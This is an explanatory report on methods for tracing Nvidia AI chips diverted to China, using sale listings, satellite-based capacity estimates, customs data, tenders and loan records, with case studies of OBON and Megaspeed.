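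The larger problem is that several sellers can advertise the same machine. According to World Journal, a broker told the Chinese magazine Caijing that he flew from Nanjing to Shenzhen to follow up a lead on B300 servers and found 40 or 50 people waiting in the lobby. When he asked around, he learned that they were all middlemen. Someone counting online offers might have recorded dozens of B300 sellers when there was perhaps one server, or none. To reduce double counting, an investigator can group listings that share a photograph, a quantity and a location, and treat each group as one claimed stock. This method will miss duplicates if middlemen rewrite the advert and take their own pictures, unless a serial number is visible.

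Washington Post reporters also could not verify that anyone had a B300 server at Shenzhen's Huaqiangbei market in November 2026, though they saw RTX 5090 gaming cards and RTX PRO 6000 workstation cards, according to Dir.bg's *Американските санкции не спират търговията с чипове на Nvidia в Китай*. A trader named Wu made some calls and quoted about $3 million for a B300 server, and other sellers asked up to $3.4 million, according to Tom's Hardware's *Export-banned Nvidia Blackwell B300 servers are openly for sale in China*. The similar quotes may not be independent, because the sellers could all have been phoning the same supplier.

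Sellers kept the goods in warehouses and would show them only after a prepayment, according to The Insider's *WP*. That could be normal caution with a $3 million machine, or it could be how the fraud works. Price is a rough check on a listing, though it won't catch a scammer who asks the going rate. Wu said a B300 server had cost $2 million two months earlier, so anyone advertising one for $1 million in November was probably using an old listing or baiting buyers.

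### Contracts and a test purchase

For its July 2025 investigation, the Financial Times examined dozens of sales contracts as well as company filings, and interviewed people with direct knowledge of the deals, according to PC Gamer's *Financial Times report suggests chip smugglers shifted an alleged $1 billion worth*. It therefore did not have to rely on sellers' adverts when it concluded that at least $1 billion worth of restricted Nvidia chips had reached China in about three months, after Washington restricted the H20 in April. Singh (2025) reports in *Nvidia AI chips worth US$1 billion entered China despite U.S. curbs* that distributors in Guangdong, Zhejiang and Anhui provinces had sold B200s, H100s and H200s, and that the first B200 sales to data-centre suppliers came in May.

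The "racks" mentioned in reports of the investigation were eight-GPU systems about the size of a large suitcase, not Nvidia's 72-GPU racks. They sold for 3 million to 3.5 million yuan (up to about $490,000), roughly 50% above US prices. The company Gate of the Era and its affiliates sold almost $400 million worth from mid-May. At $489,000 per server, that is about 820 servers, or 6,500 B200s.

The Financial Times supported its reporting with images of packaging and installations with Supermicro, Dell and Asus logos. Sellers had posted some of these images on social media. The logos identify the makers of the advertised servers, but the newspaper did not suggest that the three companies knew about the sales. According to Engadget's *$1 billion of NVIDIA AI chips were reportedly sold in China*, Nvidia told the newspaper that building data centres from smuggled products was "a losing proposition"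 because Nvidia supports only authorised products. Some sellers offered to test the machines before handing them over, which suggests that buyers were also worried about going without Nvidia's support.

Contracts are better evidence than listings because they give a buyer, a seller, a quantity and a date, but they don't show whether the servers were delivered. A server that passes through three distributors can also produce three contracts, which would inflate the total unless someone removed the duplicates. The $1 billion figure was an estimate, according to Export Compliance Daily's *$1 Billion of Advanced Nvidia Chips Smuggled to China Earlier This Year* (2025), and Reuters could not verify it independently. Contracts are private, so outside researchers can't repeat the count. Even so, the contracts are stronger evidence of large sales than either of the 2024 surveys.

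In August 2025, Gamers Nexus released a documentary of about three and a half hours. Burke began by searching Alibaba for banned GPUs by name, messaging the sellers and telling them he wanted to make a video. He then looked for one person at each stage of the supply chain, from a professor in Hong Kong who used restricted GPUs, through middlemen and a repair shop, to a man in the United States who bought cards through small ads and took them to China. The team spent three weeks in six cities in China, Hong Kong and Taiwan, and bought a GPU that it describes as smuggled, according to Online Journalism Awards' *THE NVIDIA AI GPU BLACK MARKET*.

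*Gamers Nexus Investigation Reveals Sprawling AI GPU Black Market Operation In China* (Law, 2025) reports that Burke bought an RTX 5090 and carried it out of a middleman's office in Shenzhen. A purchase establishes where the item was and when, and the buyer can take it apart to confirm what it is. But the RTX 5090 is a gaming card that one person can carry, so the purchase shows little about the trade in eight-GPU servers. It also doesn't prove that the card crossed a border, because Burke says that factories in China assemble RTX 5090s and that hardware can disappear from them.

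He made his most important observation at a testing company in Taiwan, in a room where the company did not let him film. In the ChinaTalk interview, he said he saw Nvidia Grace Blackwell systems there, the family that includes the GB200, and a man told him they would go to a customer in China after testing. Viewers have only his word for this, though he knows the hardware well. YouTube took the documentary down by 21 August after a copyright complaint.

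### An invented listing

On 9 March 2026, a seller on the Chinese app Xiaohongshu offers five H200 servers "in stock in Shenzhen" for 2.3 million yuan each. The post has four pictures. The first shows a carton with an air-freight label from Kuala Lumpur to Hong Kong. The second shows an open Supermicro server with a Hopper baseboard. The third shows a driver table listing eight H200s with 141 GB of memory each, beside a clock reading 2 December 2025. The fourth shows similar cartons in a warehouse with Chinese safety signs. A reverse image search finds no older copies of the pictures.

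| To establish | What the listing supports | What remains unproved |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Which item | Hopper board; name and memory both fit the H200 | That the screen belongs to the server in the picture |
| Where | Chinese signs; a carton that went to Hong Kong | That the warehouse is in Shenzhen, or that the server is in it |
| When | On or before 9 March 2026 | The December date, since anyone can set a clock |
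| Who holds it | An account claiming to have stock | Whether the seller owns anything; the end user, who may not exist yet |
| Whether the transfer was unauthorised | A route that doesn't fit a licensed sale | That no licence exists, and that the carton held this server |

The case depends heavily on whether the clock is right. If the server was in Shenzhen on 2 December, it was there before licensed H200 sales began, and almost certainly without permission. If only the upload date is reliable, the server could be a licensed import, though a route through Kuala Lumpur would be inconsistent with that. The air-freight label is therefore important evidence if it belongs to the server.

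Only the seller's word supports the number of servers, because someone with a single server could have taken all four pictures of one open machine and some closed cartons. An investigator should record the listing as one claimed H200 server and ask the seller for a live video of the serial label.

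## Satellite images and the capacity of data centres

A photograph or sale listing rarely shows more than a few servers. Tens of thousands of chips working together need a large building, a grid connection and cooling equipment, and much of this is visible from above. An investigator can use satellite images to estimate how many chips a building could run, although the images don't show the chips themselves.

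For a site in China, the capacity estimate gives an upper bound on how many diverted chips could be in use there. For a company in Malaysia or Thailand that has bought thousands of servers, it helps show whether the company had anywhere to run them.

### Finding a data centre from above

Much of the published measurement comes from Epoch AI, a research institute. Its *AI Data Centers* covered 75 sites in North America, Europe and Asia in August 2026, and its *Methodology* explains how the institute finds and measures them.

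The first lead is often a text, such as a company announcement or news article, that places a data centre in a particular city or county. Epoch then searches satellite images of the area by eye. After reading that Amazon had data centres in Madison County, Mississippi, Epoch's researchers looked through images of the county for freshly cleared land. They found large new buildings there and compared them with a known Amazon data centre in Indiana.

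Free images are enough for this first pass. The European Sentinel-2 satellites photograph the same place every few days, with pixels 10 metres wide. Single cooling units are too small to make out, but cleared land, new walls and finished roofs are visible. A series of images therefore gives approximate dates for each stage of construction.

The next step needs commercial images with pixels of 30 cm or less, which brokers sell from archives or order from satellite operators. Analysts look for three features that together distinguish an AI data centre from a warehouse or factory:

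- Cooling units are rectangular boxes with fans on top, usually on the roof or around the building. The fans sometimes look like dark holes.
- Backup generators are rectangular units in a row beside the building, sometimes with exhaust stacks.
- A substation connects the site to the grid. In the United States it usually looks like a grey slab covered with boxes and cables. In China a rectangular building often hides it, but cables still come out.

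Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025) points out that cooling equipment is especially hard to hide at a large site. There are exceptions, such as Amazon's standard buildings, which have no obvious fans outside even though a single building can hold tens of thousands of the company's own Trainium chips.

Smaller sites are easier to miss. Epoch estimates that its database covers 46% of the world's deployed AI computing, with a 90% confidence interval of 30% to 79%, and warns that there are many data centres below 100 MW. A buyer of diverted chips does not need a large site, because ten thousand B200s require about 20 MW, by the calculation below, and could share a building with ordinary servers.

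### From fans to megawatts

Computers turn nearly all the electricity they use into heat, so the amount of heat that a building's cooling equipment can remove indicates how much power its computers can use.

Epoch collected specifications for hundreds of cooling products and found that the number of fans, their diameter and the unit's floor space, all of which are visible, predict how much heat a unit can remove. Epoch uses different formulas for different equipment, including air-cooled chillers, which refrigerate water and blow the heat away, and cooling towers, which work by evaporating water. The main input for air-cooled chillers is the number of fans.

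The next step is to convert heat into IT power, the electricity available to the computers themselves:

$$\text{IT power} = \frac{\text{heat removed per unit} \times \text{number of units}}{\text{cooling overhead}}$$

The overhead accounts for heat from power supplies and lighting, which the cooling system must also remove. Multiplying IT power by a second ratio, the peak power usage effectiveness (PUE), gives the power of the whole facility. Epoch assumes a peak PUE of 1.2 for the largest cloud companies and 1.4 for others, unless it has better evidence.

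One of Google's buildings in Omaha, Nebraska, has seven cooling towers, each with two fans 5.5 metres across. Epoch's formula gives 210.5 MW of cooling, or about 30 MW per tower. This is close to the figure from a permit for the site, which lists a capacity of 144,480 gallons of water a minute, or 212 MW at the industry's standard conversion of 4,396 watts of cooling for every 3 gallons a minute. The cooling overhead must lie between 1 and the peak PUE, so if Google's peak PUE is 1.2, the building's IT power is between 175 and 210 MW.

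According to the product specifications, real cooling capacity can be between half and twice what the formula predicts, depending on how the operator runs the equipment. Epoch has not seen errors that large in practice. Where it had reference values, its estimates fell between 77% and 118% of them, though this is a generous test because Epoch had used the same data to tune the model. Its further analysis suggests that 80% of estimates are within a factor of 1.4 of the true value.

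Mistaking one kind of cooling equipment for another can cause a larger error. Epoch first got 1.5 GW for a Microsoft building in Wisconsin by applying its cooling-tower formula to units that turned out to be air-cooled condensers. An analyst could catch that error because 1.5 GW was unrealistic for a building of that size, but a similar mistake at a smaller site might produce a believable number.

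Other documents can narrow the range of capacity estimates. For the Stargate campus in Abilene, Texas, which OpenAI uses, Epoch had six sources with figures between 139 MW and 190 MW for each building's total power, and it settled on 147 MW. Local authorities in the United States often publish air-quality permits that list a data centre's backup generators. Investigators studying other countries may find no such permits online and have to rely more on the images.

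An ordinary image also can't show whether the equipment is switched on. Epoch sometimes checks this with thermal images from drones, since warm exhaust from the cooling units means that something inside is using power. Thermal images can also help to identify the type of cooling. However, few outside investigators could fly a drone over a data centre in Xinjiang, and thermal images from free satellites are too coarse to pick out individual units. Even a sharp thermal image shows only that computers are running, not who made them.

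### From megawatts to chips

To turn IT power into a number of chips, an analyst divides it by the power each chip needs, including its share of the server and of the network:

$$\text{number of chips} = \frac{\text{IT power}}{\text{chip power} \times \text{server overhead} \times \text{IT overhead}}$$

The server overhead covers the processors, memory and fans that surround the GPUs. The IT overhead covers computing equipment outside the AI servers, and Epoch sets it at 1.14.

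According to Nvidia's specifications, an H100 uses up to 700 watts, and Nvidia's own eight-GPU H100 server uses up to 10.2 kW. That is 1.275 kW per chip, or 1.82 times the power of the chip alone. Multiplying by Epoch's 1.14 gives about 1.45 kW of IT power per H100. The eight-GPU B200 server uses up to about 14.3 kW, which gives 2.04 kW per chip with the same multiplier.

Developers' plans provide a rough check on estimates of power per chip. The Next Web's *Nvidia-backed Firmus will build a 360MW AI data centre in Indonesia* reports a plan for up to 170,000 Nvidia chips at the site, or about 2.1 kW each. This is roughly consistent with the estimates, although the chips will be newer and the 360 MW may include cooling.

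The analyst has to choose a chip before the calculation can give a number. VNET, a Chinese data-centre operator, has a campus at Ulanqab in Inner Mongolia. Epoch AI's *VNET Bayin Ulanqab* put it at 221 MW of IT power and 123,000 H100-equivalents in August 2026. Satellite images showed that the ninth building had all its chillers and lacked only a roof, so Epoch expected it to start operating by the end of the year. The table shows how many chips 221 MW could run if they were all the same Nvidia model.

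| Assumed chip | IT power per chip | Chips in 221 MW | H100-equivalents |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| H20 | About 1.1 kW | 199,000 | Roughly 30,000 |
| H100 | 1.45 kW | 152,000 | 152,000 |
| B200 | 2.04 kW | 108,000 | 247,000 |

The H20 row assumes a 400-watt chip in a server that otherwise uses as much power as an H100 server. The H20's computing speed is only a sixth to a seventh of an H100's, so a campus full of H20s would have about an eighth of the computing power of the same campus full of B200s, although the chillers would look the same.

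Epoch's own figure works out at 1.8 kW per H100-equivalent, so Epoch must have assumed hardware that is less efficient on average than the H100. When Epoch doesn't know which chips a site has, it infers them from estimates of what the owner or user had bought by then. This is reasonable for estimating a country's computing power, but using the result as evidence of which chips are in the building would be circular.

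The image is therefore no evidence that VNET has diverted chips, because the campus could run entirely on H20s bought before April 2025, on Chinese-made chips, or on a mixture. The image does limit how many chips the campus could plausibly power. For example, 300,000 smuggled B200s at Ulanqab would require about 610 MW, which is nearly three times Epoch's estimate and outside its factor-of-two error.

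### Plans for 115,000 chips in western China

A Bloomberg investigation of 8 July 2025, listed in the Uyghur Human Rights Project's *The Uyghur Reader* (2025), found Chinese plans to run restricted Nvidia chips in the desert. According to The Decoder, the plans were to use more than 115,000 H100s or H200s in 39 data centres in Xinjiang and Qinghai. Neither chip could lawfully enter China at the time.

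Bloomberg's reporters got the chip models and numbers by analysing investment approvals, tenders and corporate disclosures. One of the more ambitious plans came from an energy company, Nyocor, which intended to install 250 H100 servers in its first phase and lease them to Infinigence AI, a computing company. None of the project documents explained how the developers would obtain restricted chips. The companies, state officials and central government declined to comment.

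About 70% of the planned computing capacity was to go into a single government-backed complex near Yiwu, a desert city in Xinjiang. The Asia Business Daily's *China Secures 115,000 Nvidia AI Chips to Build Data Centers* reports that Bloomberg confirmed a data-centre construction site on the city's outskirts. The construction made the plan more credible, because somebody was spending money on it. But images of a building site, or a visit to it, can't show which chips will go inside or whether the developer has any. The newspaper's headline is wrong to say that China had secured the chips, since Bloomberg found plans to install them but no sign that China had obtained them.

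Bloomberg said it had no evidence that China had amassed 115,000 banned chips or could do so, according to excerpts on the link blog skybrian-links. Nor had it found that smaller numbers of smuggled chips were going to centralised sites. The people familiar with US investigations whom it interviewed hadn't known about the construction in Xinjiang. They believed there were banned chips in China but were not aware of a smuggling network that could supply more than 100,000 to one place. Nvidia responded that smuggled products could not support efficient data centres at scale, according to RCR Wireless' *China aims to deploy 115,000 Nvidia AI GPUs*.

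Analysts could later use satellite images to check whether the plan went ahead. At 1.45 kW each, 115,000 Hopper chips need about 167 MW, and 70% of that is 117 MW, more than half the capacity of VNET's campus. Cooling equipment on that scale should be easy to see near Yiwu. If it never appears, the developers have not carried out the plan in full. If it does appear, the halls could still contain Chinese chips, because a developer who failed to get H100s would probably fill the building with something else. Nyocor's 250 servers need only about 3 MW, which is too little to pick out reliably at a large complex.

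US officials later became less sceptical about the quantity. They now think China has smuggled at least 115,000 chips, according to Bloomberg's sources, cited in Engadget's *NVIDIA's smuggling problem is getting worse*. That estimate makes the developers' plan seem more plausible than it did in 2025, but it doesn't show that any of the chips are in Xinjiang.

### OBON and Thailand's electricity

The calculation can be more informative outside China, where the number of chips is sometimes known and the question is whether the buyer could have used them. The clearest example is OBON, a company in Bangkok. Bloomberg's sources, cited in AsiaOne's *US suspects Nvidia chips smuggled to Alibaba via Thailand, Bloomberg News reports*, identify OBON as the unnamed intermediary that prosecutors say bought $2.5 billion of Supermicro servers, most of which allegedly went to China.

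Epoch AI converts the $2.5 billion into about 80,000 chips, half of them B200s. If the other half were Hopper chips, running them all would take:

$$40{,}000 \times 2.04\text{ kW} + 40{,}000 \times 1.45\text{ kW} \approx 140\text{ MW}$$

US officials reportedly estimate that OBON needs 100 MW. Their figure may differ from Epoch's because of the price assumed for each server. Epoch's chip count implies a price of about $250,000 per eight-GPU server. At $350,000, the same money would buy 57,000 chips, which would need 100 MW if the mix of chips were the same.

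Either figure is large for Thailand, which has only a few hundred megawatts of AI data centres in operation, according to Engadget. If the total were 300 MW, OBON would have needed between a third and almost half of it. A project that size would be hard to miss, even without satellite images.

Nvidia rejects the idea that this should have been a warning sign. A spokesperson called a start-up's growth plan in a friendly country "an opportunity for America", and said that companies can borrow against servers to secure data-centre space. A young company may order servers before it has a building, but OBON would then have needed a building under construction or a very large lease, and an investigator could look for both. The indictment also alleges that the intermediary lacked the capacity to store or use the servers. If prosecutors prove this, it would rule out the simplest innocent explanation,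 that the servers were being stored until a data centre was ready.

### Megaspeed's missing 50,000

Megaspeed, a Singapore company that rents out Nvidia chips, is a harder case because it does have working data centres. Cryptopolitan's *Megaspeed’s Nvidia imports far exceed usage data, stoking China diversion concerns* (2025), which summarises a Bloomberg investigation, reports that the company imported at least $4.6 billion of Nvidia hardware containing 136,000 GPUs between its launch in 2023 and November 2025. Bloomberg took these numbers from Malaysian and Indonesian customs records. Nvidia's inspectors catalogued servers and racks equivalent to about 86,000 GPUs across Megaspeed's sites, according to a Bloomberg passage quoted by Epoch. That is about 50,000 fewer than the company imported.

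The reported numbers are not entirely consistent. Cryptopolitan also relays that more than half of the imports were Blackwell hardware, and that Nvidia's teams saw only a few thousand Blackwell GPUs at the data centres. If "more than half" refers to the number of chips, fewer than 68,000 were older models, so a catalogue of 86,000 must include at least 18,000 Blackwells. The numbers fit better if it refers to the value of the imports, since Blackwell chips cost more. Either way, most of the missing chips would be Blackwells, and Epoch assumes 80%.

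With that mix, the missing chips would need about 96 MW of IT power, or roughly 134 MW for the whole facility at Epoch's default PUE of 1.4. If all 50,000 were Hopper chips, the IT power would fall to 73 MW. The 86,000 chips that Nvidia catalogued would need about 125 MW if they were all Hopper. Megaspeed's full fleet would use about as much power as VNET's nine-building campus.

Malaysia can supply 96 MW more easily than Thailand, because Johor, the state next to Singapore, has become a major data-centre hub. The missing chips could also be spread over several buildings. The capacity test is therefore much weaker for Megaspeed than for OBON, and the case depends on whether there is a good explanation for where the chips are.

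One possibility is that the chips are in storage. Satellite imagery cannot rule this out, because boxed chips use no power. In eight-GPU servers, 50,000 chips would take up 6,250 pallets, which would fit in one large warehouse. Megaspeed also had a reason to buy early, because a US permit system for Southeast Asia, which the Trump administration scrapped, had been due to start on 15 May 2025. Megaspeed made most of its purchases in the six weeks before that date. An Nvidia official told Bloomberg that Nvidia had inspected separate warehouses and confirmed that the hardware had not gone to China, but would not say whether the stored quantities matched the gap.

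Storage is a less convincing explanation over a long period. Most of the Blackwell chips had arrived more than six months before Bloomberg published its report in December 2025. Epoch values the 50,000 chips at around $1.7 billion, so if they stay useful for five years, they lose about $28 million in value each month they are in storage.

Megaspeed could also be renting halls inside other firms' data centres, as companies of this kind often do, and no image can show whose servers are running there. Bridge Data Centres, which the investment firm Bain Capital owns, had set aside 68.4 MW for Megaspeed. In February 2026, Bridge told its lenders that another company, Zenlayer, had taken over all of that capacity, according to Free Malaysia Today's *Bain Capital’s data centre unit cuts ties with Nvidia buyer* (2026). If the 68.4 MW was IT power, it could have run about 36,000 of the missing chips,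 leaving 14,000 unaccounted for. But Megaspeed may have intended the space for chips already in the catalogue, and any chips that were in those halls, or on their way there, have since had to go somewhere else.

Nanos, Nishball and Patel report in *MegaSpeed*, a profile for the research firm SemiAnalysis, that they had been tracking Megaspeed's "massive buildout" across Malaysia, with Alibaba as the main customer. They could not get access to any of the company's services for testing, which might mean that Alibaba had rented everything. Megaspeed's accounts also suggest a real rental business, with revenue of $294 million in 2024, according to Head Topics, a website that compiles news reports partly by machine. A company with a real rental business could still divert some of its chips.

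Satellite images are best suited to testing whether construction was delayed. If Megaspeed bought the chips for halls that were running late, the roofs and chillers of those halls should have appeared in the months after the chips arrived. Johor would be a reasonable place to start, because MSFusion, one of the companies that the US government has since blacklisted with Megaspeed, has a campus listed there in a data-centre directory. Baxtel's *MSFusion Johor Campus* also lists "Megaspeed AI Sites" among nearby locations. Free images could date the buildings, and a commercial image could allow a rough estimate of the cooling capacity. A finished site with about 100 MW of unexplained cooling would make the delay explanation much more believable, though an investigator would still need to know whose chips were inside.

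Finally, Megaspeed may have sold some of the chips. A sale to another Malaysian company could be lawful and would leave no customs record. Exports are easier to check because Malaysia has required permits since July 2025 for exporting or transhipping advanced US AI chips, according to Tom's Hardware's *Malaysia and Singapore step up Nvidia AI chip probes*. Most of the chips had arrived before then, and a shipment in May or June 2025 would have needed no such permit.

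Storage and late construction together seem the most plausible innocent explanation, given the rush to buy before May 2025. But only Nvidia has vouched for the warehouses, and it has not published a count. The 50,000 is best read as the number of chips nobody has publicly accounted for, not as an estimate of how many reached China. Epoch's model likewise allows for anything from zero to 50,000 of Megaspeed's chips having gone there.

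### Megaspeed's ownership and the investigations

Investigators are also asking whether Megaspeed is a Chinese company in practice. If it had a Chinese parent, every restricted chip sent to it since November 2023 would have needed a licence under the headquarters test, including those still in Malaysia, so the capacity calculations would hardly matter.

Megaspeed was once the overseas arm of 7Road, a Chinese gaming and cloud company with state investors, according to Tom's Hardware's account of a New York Times investigation. Head Topics reports that its direct owner is now Swiftdata, a Singapore company that shares Megaspeed's office address. C4ADS (2026) found a web of ultimate owners who "may have ties" to China, which would not establish where the parent has its headquarters. Nvidia has said that Megaspeed is entirely owned and operated outside China and has no Chinese shareholders.

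Nvidia's statements about the chips became more guarded. In mid-November 2025 it said its visits had confirmed that the GPUs were "where they are supposed to be". A month later it said it had identified "substantially" all of them and would visit again. Nvidia had already put Megaspeed on a "no sell" list in June 2025, after Commerce officials asked for its sales records, according to a joint statement by the US Commerce and Justice Departments reported in Mint's *US began investigating Singaporean company Megaspeed in 2024*.

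Hardware apparently kept arriving. Bloomberg's customs data include a batch of Blackwells in November 2025, and Reuters saw shipping records showing that Megaspeed's Indonesian subsidiary imported Nvidia hardware as late as 2026, according to The Straits Times' *Taiwan’s Gigabyte traces AI servers reportedly found in China to Malaysian customer*. The suppliers included a unit of the Taiwanese server maker Gigabyte. Nvidia sells most of its data-centre GPUs through other companies, so its own list may not have stopped their deliveries.

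The Commerce Department has been investigating Megaspeed since 2024. In June 2025 its officials and Singaporean police inspected the company and interviewed its chief executive. The Justice Department later took the lead in a criminal inquiry. The US authorities have not disclosed any charges. Megaspeed denies wrongdoing and says it follows US export controls.

On 23 November 2026 the Commerce Department put Megaspeed and six other companies in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand on its Entity List, a blacklist of companies that need a licence for US goods, which the department will normally refuse. Eastland and Diaz report in *US blacklists Megaspeed, firm at centre of Nvidia chip-smuggling probe* that one of the seven is a Singapore unit of Alibaba, which denies ever diverting restricted chips. Bot Mutiny's *Commerce Adds Megaspeed and Six Other Companies to Entity List* (2026) notes that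 the rule cites a "significant risk" of diversion but does not state that any diversion occurred. The listing is therefore weak evidence about the missing 50,000, although the department may know more than it has published. Four days after the listing, Bloomberg reported that a Shanghai data centre linked to Megaspeed's founder had a rack of 72 Blackwell chips.

Malaysia's trade ministry is working with customs to find out whether Megaspeed's subsidiary Speedmatrix re-exported any chips, according to AsiaOne's *Malaysia probes possible chip re-exports by S'pore-based Megaspeed's subsidiary SpeedMatrix* (2026). Prime Minister Anwar Ibrahim has said there is no evidence that any left the country. Singapore's prime minister has confirmed that his country is investigating possible breaches of its own laws, according to The News International's *Singapore doubles down on Megaspeed investigation*.

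Megaspeed has hired an American law firm to carry out a "comprehensive census" of its GPUs, according to CNA's *Nvidia customer Megaspeed says it cooperated with US inspections* (2026). Megaspeed has not disclosed how many it owns or which models. If the firm publishes serial numbers and locations, Nvidia and the server makers could check them against their sales records and identify any machines that are missing.

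## Chinese tenders, company filings, research papers and job adverts

Chinese loan documents already contain serial numbers of the kind that Megaspeed's lawyers may publish. Some belong to servers whose Nvidia chips had no known lawful way into the country. The borrowers had little reason to leave them out, because buying and selling high-end US chips is not illegal in China, as Reuters noted in January 2024 (*China's military and government acquire Nvidia chips despite US ban*, The Straits Times).

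Chinese public bodies must publish tenders, and listed companies must disclose large deals and guarantees. Companies that borrow against equipment must register details of the loan in a database run by the central bank's credit agency, according to El Financiero's *Empresa de Alice Huang tenía chips Nvidia prohibidos en China* (2026), a Spanish version of a Bloomberg report. Researchers and recruiters are not required to name their hardware, but they often do because readers and applicants want to know what it is.

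These records usually identify the organisation that uses the chips, which a seller's photograph almost never does. They reveal much less about how the chips reached that organisation.

### Reading a tender notice

A Chinese public purchase can produce several notices: a plan, an invitation to bid, an award, and sometimes a contract and an acceptance notice after the buyer has checked the goods. An investigator who searches only for chip names will miss some purchases, because a notice may list only the server model. In the 2024 search for the New York Times, C4ADS therefore looked for both restricted chips and servers that would contain them. The chip may also appear only in an attached specification, so the attachments are worth opening.

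The award notice is usually the one to count. *Exclusive-China acquired recently banned Nvidia chips in Super Micro, Dell servers*, a 2024 Reuters study by Baptista, Potkin and Cherney, used only tenders with announced winners. According to the study, Chinese law requires the purchasing agency to check that a supplier can fulfil the order before it announces the winner. An award is much better evidence than a sale listing, but it comes before delivery, and the supplier may fail to find the chips or may deliver something else.

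Reuters found a short record on the website of Northwestern Polytechnical University in Xi'an showing that the university had bought Nvidia H200 chips, according to The Straits Times' *PLA-linked Chinese university bought Nvidia H200 chips despite US blacklist, records show*.

| Entry | In the record | What an investigator can infer |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Buyer | The university, for its management school | The end user has been on the US Entity List since 2001 |
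| Supplier | Shaanxi Bosuan Network Technology | This is only the last seller, and Reuters could not find its contact details |
| Model | H200 | Licensed sales to China exist, but Washington normally refuses licences for blacklisted buyers |
| Quantity | Two | Probably add-in cards, since the modules in standard servers usually come in eights |
| Price | 874,700 yuan ($123,000) | About 437,000 yuan per chip |
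| Date | 21 October 2026 | Licensed H200 sales had begun by then |
| Delivery | The purchase record alone doesn't prove it | An acceptance notice would help |

This H200 purchase in October 2026 is strong evidence of diversion if the supplier delivered, because the buyer is blacklisted. The same purchase by most other Chinese buyers would be weak evidence. The H200 came out after the 2022 controls, so the chips can't be stock imported before then. A licensed buyer may have imported them and then resold them, in which case the breach happened inside China and shipping records would show nothing wrong.

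The price is a little odd because eight-GPU H200 servers cost more than 6 million yuan on the mainland at the end of October, or more than 750,000 yuan per chip. The university may have paid less because add-in cards are cheaper or because it agreed the price earlier. It may also have received something other than new H200s, so an investigator would want to see the serial numbers.

The same university signed five contracts in 2026 to rent computing from Chinese companies, according to Pakistan Times' *Blacklisted Chinese University Acquires Nvidia H200 AI Chips Despite US Export Restrictions*. In January its cybersecurity school awarded two seven-month contracts, each worth about 441,000 yuan, for servers with eight H200s. Hardly any licensed H200s could have reached China by then, because the US rule allowing their sale took effect only on 15 January. If the rented servers were in China,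 they were almost certainly diverted. But a Chinese supplier can also rent out servers in Malaysia, and a contract for computing time doesn't have to give their location.

### What the tender studies found

In its January 2024 study, Reuters found more than 100 tenders in which state bodies had bought A100s, which are from the generation before Hopper. The purchases were small. The Harbin Institute of Technology, which was under US export restrictions, bought six A100s in May 2023 to train a model, and Tsinghua University bought two H100s. Neither Nvidia nor its approved retailers were among the suppliers. Reuters asked ten suppliers for comment and none replied. Nvidia said it would act if it learned of an unlawful resale.

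In the second Reuters study, Baptista and colleagues tried to isolate purchases made after the November 2023 rules took effect. In hundreds of tender documents, they found a dozen tenders that suppliers had fulfilled between 20 November and 28 February, involving ten buyers and 11 little-known sellers. The largest was worth 1.86 million yuan.

Nvidia replied that the products had been widely available before the restrictions. That explanation is reasonable for the H800 and the older A800, which Nvidia could sell in China until late October 2023, when Washington applied the new rules to them early. A reseller who filled an order on 20 November 2023 had probably imported the goods already. The explanation is weak for the H100, which had been restricted since 2022. Supermicro said its products in the tenders were older or general-purpose servers and that the suppliers were not known customers.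 Dell said it had found no evidence that it shipped the restricted configurations to the buyers Reuters named.

C4ADS's *Chinese Procurement of Restricted AI Chips* is the most recent systematic count and covers contracts from 1 July 2025 to 15 January 2026. C4ADS found that universities and research institutions had bought at least 56 restricted chips for 11.94 million yuan ($1.7 million). Many of the chips were in the large mixed orders described earlier, and the regional resellers who filled those orders often had no established licence to sell Nvidia products.

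Bundling the chips with other equipment in these orders makes them harder to find, and C4ADS describes them as "hidden". But a university fitting out a laboratory would normally order servers, storage and network equipment together, so bundling isn't evidence that the buyer wanted to conceal anything.

The four examples that C4ADS gives also offer limited support for its total of 56, because only one is an awarded contract for a named, restricted GPU. The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a state-owned institute, awarded that contract for four A100s. Shanghai Maritime University wanted two A800s and ten RTX 4090 gaming cards, but had not yet awarded the tender. The other two contracts had winners, but C4ADS lists no GPU model for either. One was for a facial-recognition server, and the other was for an Nvidia network switch, a Dell storage unit and a Huawei server.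 The remaining 52 may be better documented, and C4ADS offers the underlying records on request.

A model name can be ambiguous. Radio Free Asia reported on a tender from the city of Jinan in which the name could mean either the RTX 5090, a restricted gaming card, or the edition that Nvidia made for China. A required speed for AI work might show which card the buyer meant, because Nvidia reduced that speed in the Chinese edition, but a memory requirement would not, because both cards launched with the same amount of memory.

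C4ADS (2026) says its findings "almost certainly understate" the true volume, because it counted only chips named in the documents it could get. That seems right, but there is no sound way to scale the count up. Fifty-six chips would fill seven servers and, even if all were H100s, would be less than 0.01% of the 660,000 H100-equivalents in Epoch AI's median estimate of smuggling through 2025. The databases Reuters used covered only a fraction of state purchases, and private companies such as ByteDance, which buy far more chips than any university, don't have to publish tenders.

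A study can also miss purchases because a buyer can remove a notice after a newspaper reports on it, or word the next one differently. Investigators therefore save each notice and its attachments when they find them.

### Plans for large clusters

The most detailed public documents on large clusters are often plans, and many plans are never carried out in full. *China's AI Infrastructure Surge* (2025), by the intelligence company Strider and the US non-profit SCSP, identified 207 Chinese-owned AI data centres. The researchers looked for sites that Chinese sources described as an "intelligence computing center" (智算中心) or "supercomputing center" (超算中心), and that authoritative sources said were for uses such as deep learning. Of these sites, 106 were operating and 101 had only been announced.

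The Xinjiang and Qinghai plans for 115,000 Nvidia chips, described in the previous section, had a similar gap. Local governments approved the 39 projects in the last quarter of 2024. By June 2025, at least seven were under construction or had won tenders for AI computing services, according to RCR Wireless. Tom's Hardware's *China plans 39 AI data centers with 115,000 restricted Nvidia Hopper GPUs* reports that the energy company Nyocor planned 625 H100 servers in all. Naming the best chip available in a plan may help a developer attract investors and local subsidies. An approval naming H100s is good evidence that the developer wanted them, but it hardly shows that the developer had a supplier.

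### Loan papers from Shanghai

Loan papers describe equipment that the borrower claims to have already or is buying with the loan. They often include serial numbers, because a lender that may have to seize a server wants to know exactly which one it is.

In November 2026, Bloomberg reported that Shanghai Longjie Yaoteng had pledged 193 servers as collateral in January 2025. The servers were at a data centre called the Yangtze River Delta Project. Alice Huang, the founder of Megaspeed, set up the borrower's parent company, Shanghai Longteng, about a decade ago. In 2017 she transferred her shares to Huang Yu, who kept a majority until January 2026. The Information identified Huang Yu as her sister. According to El Financiero, the records don't show how the company got the chips or whether Alice Huang was personally involved.

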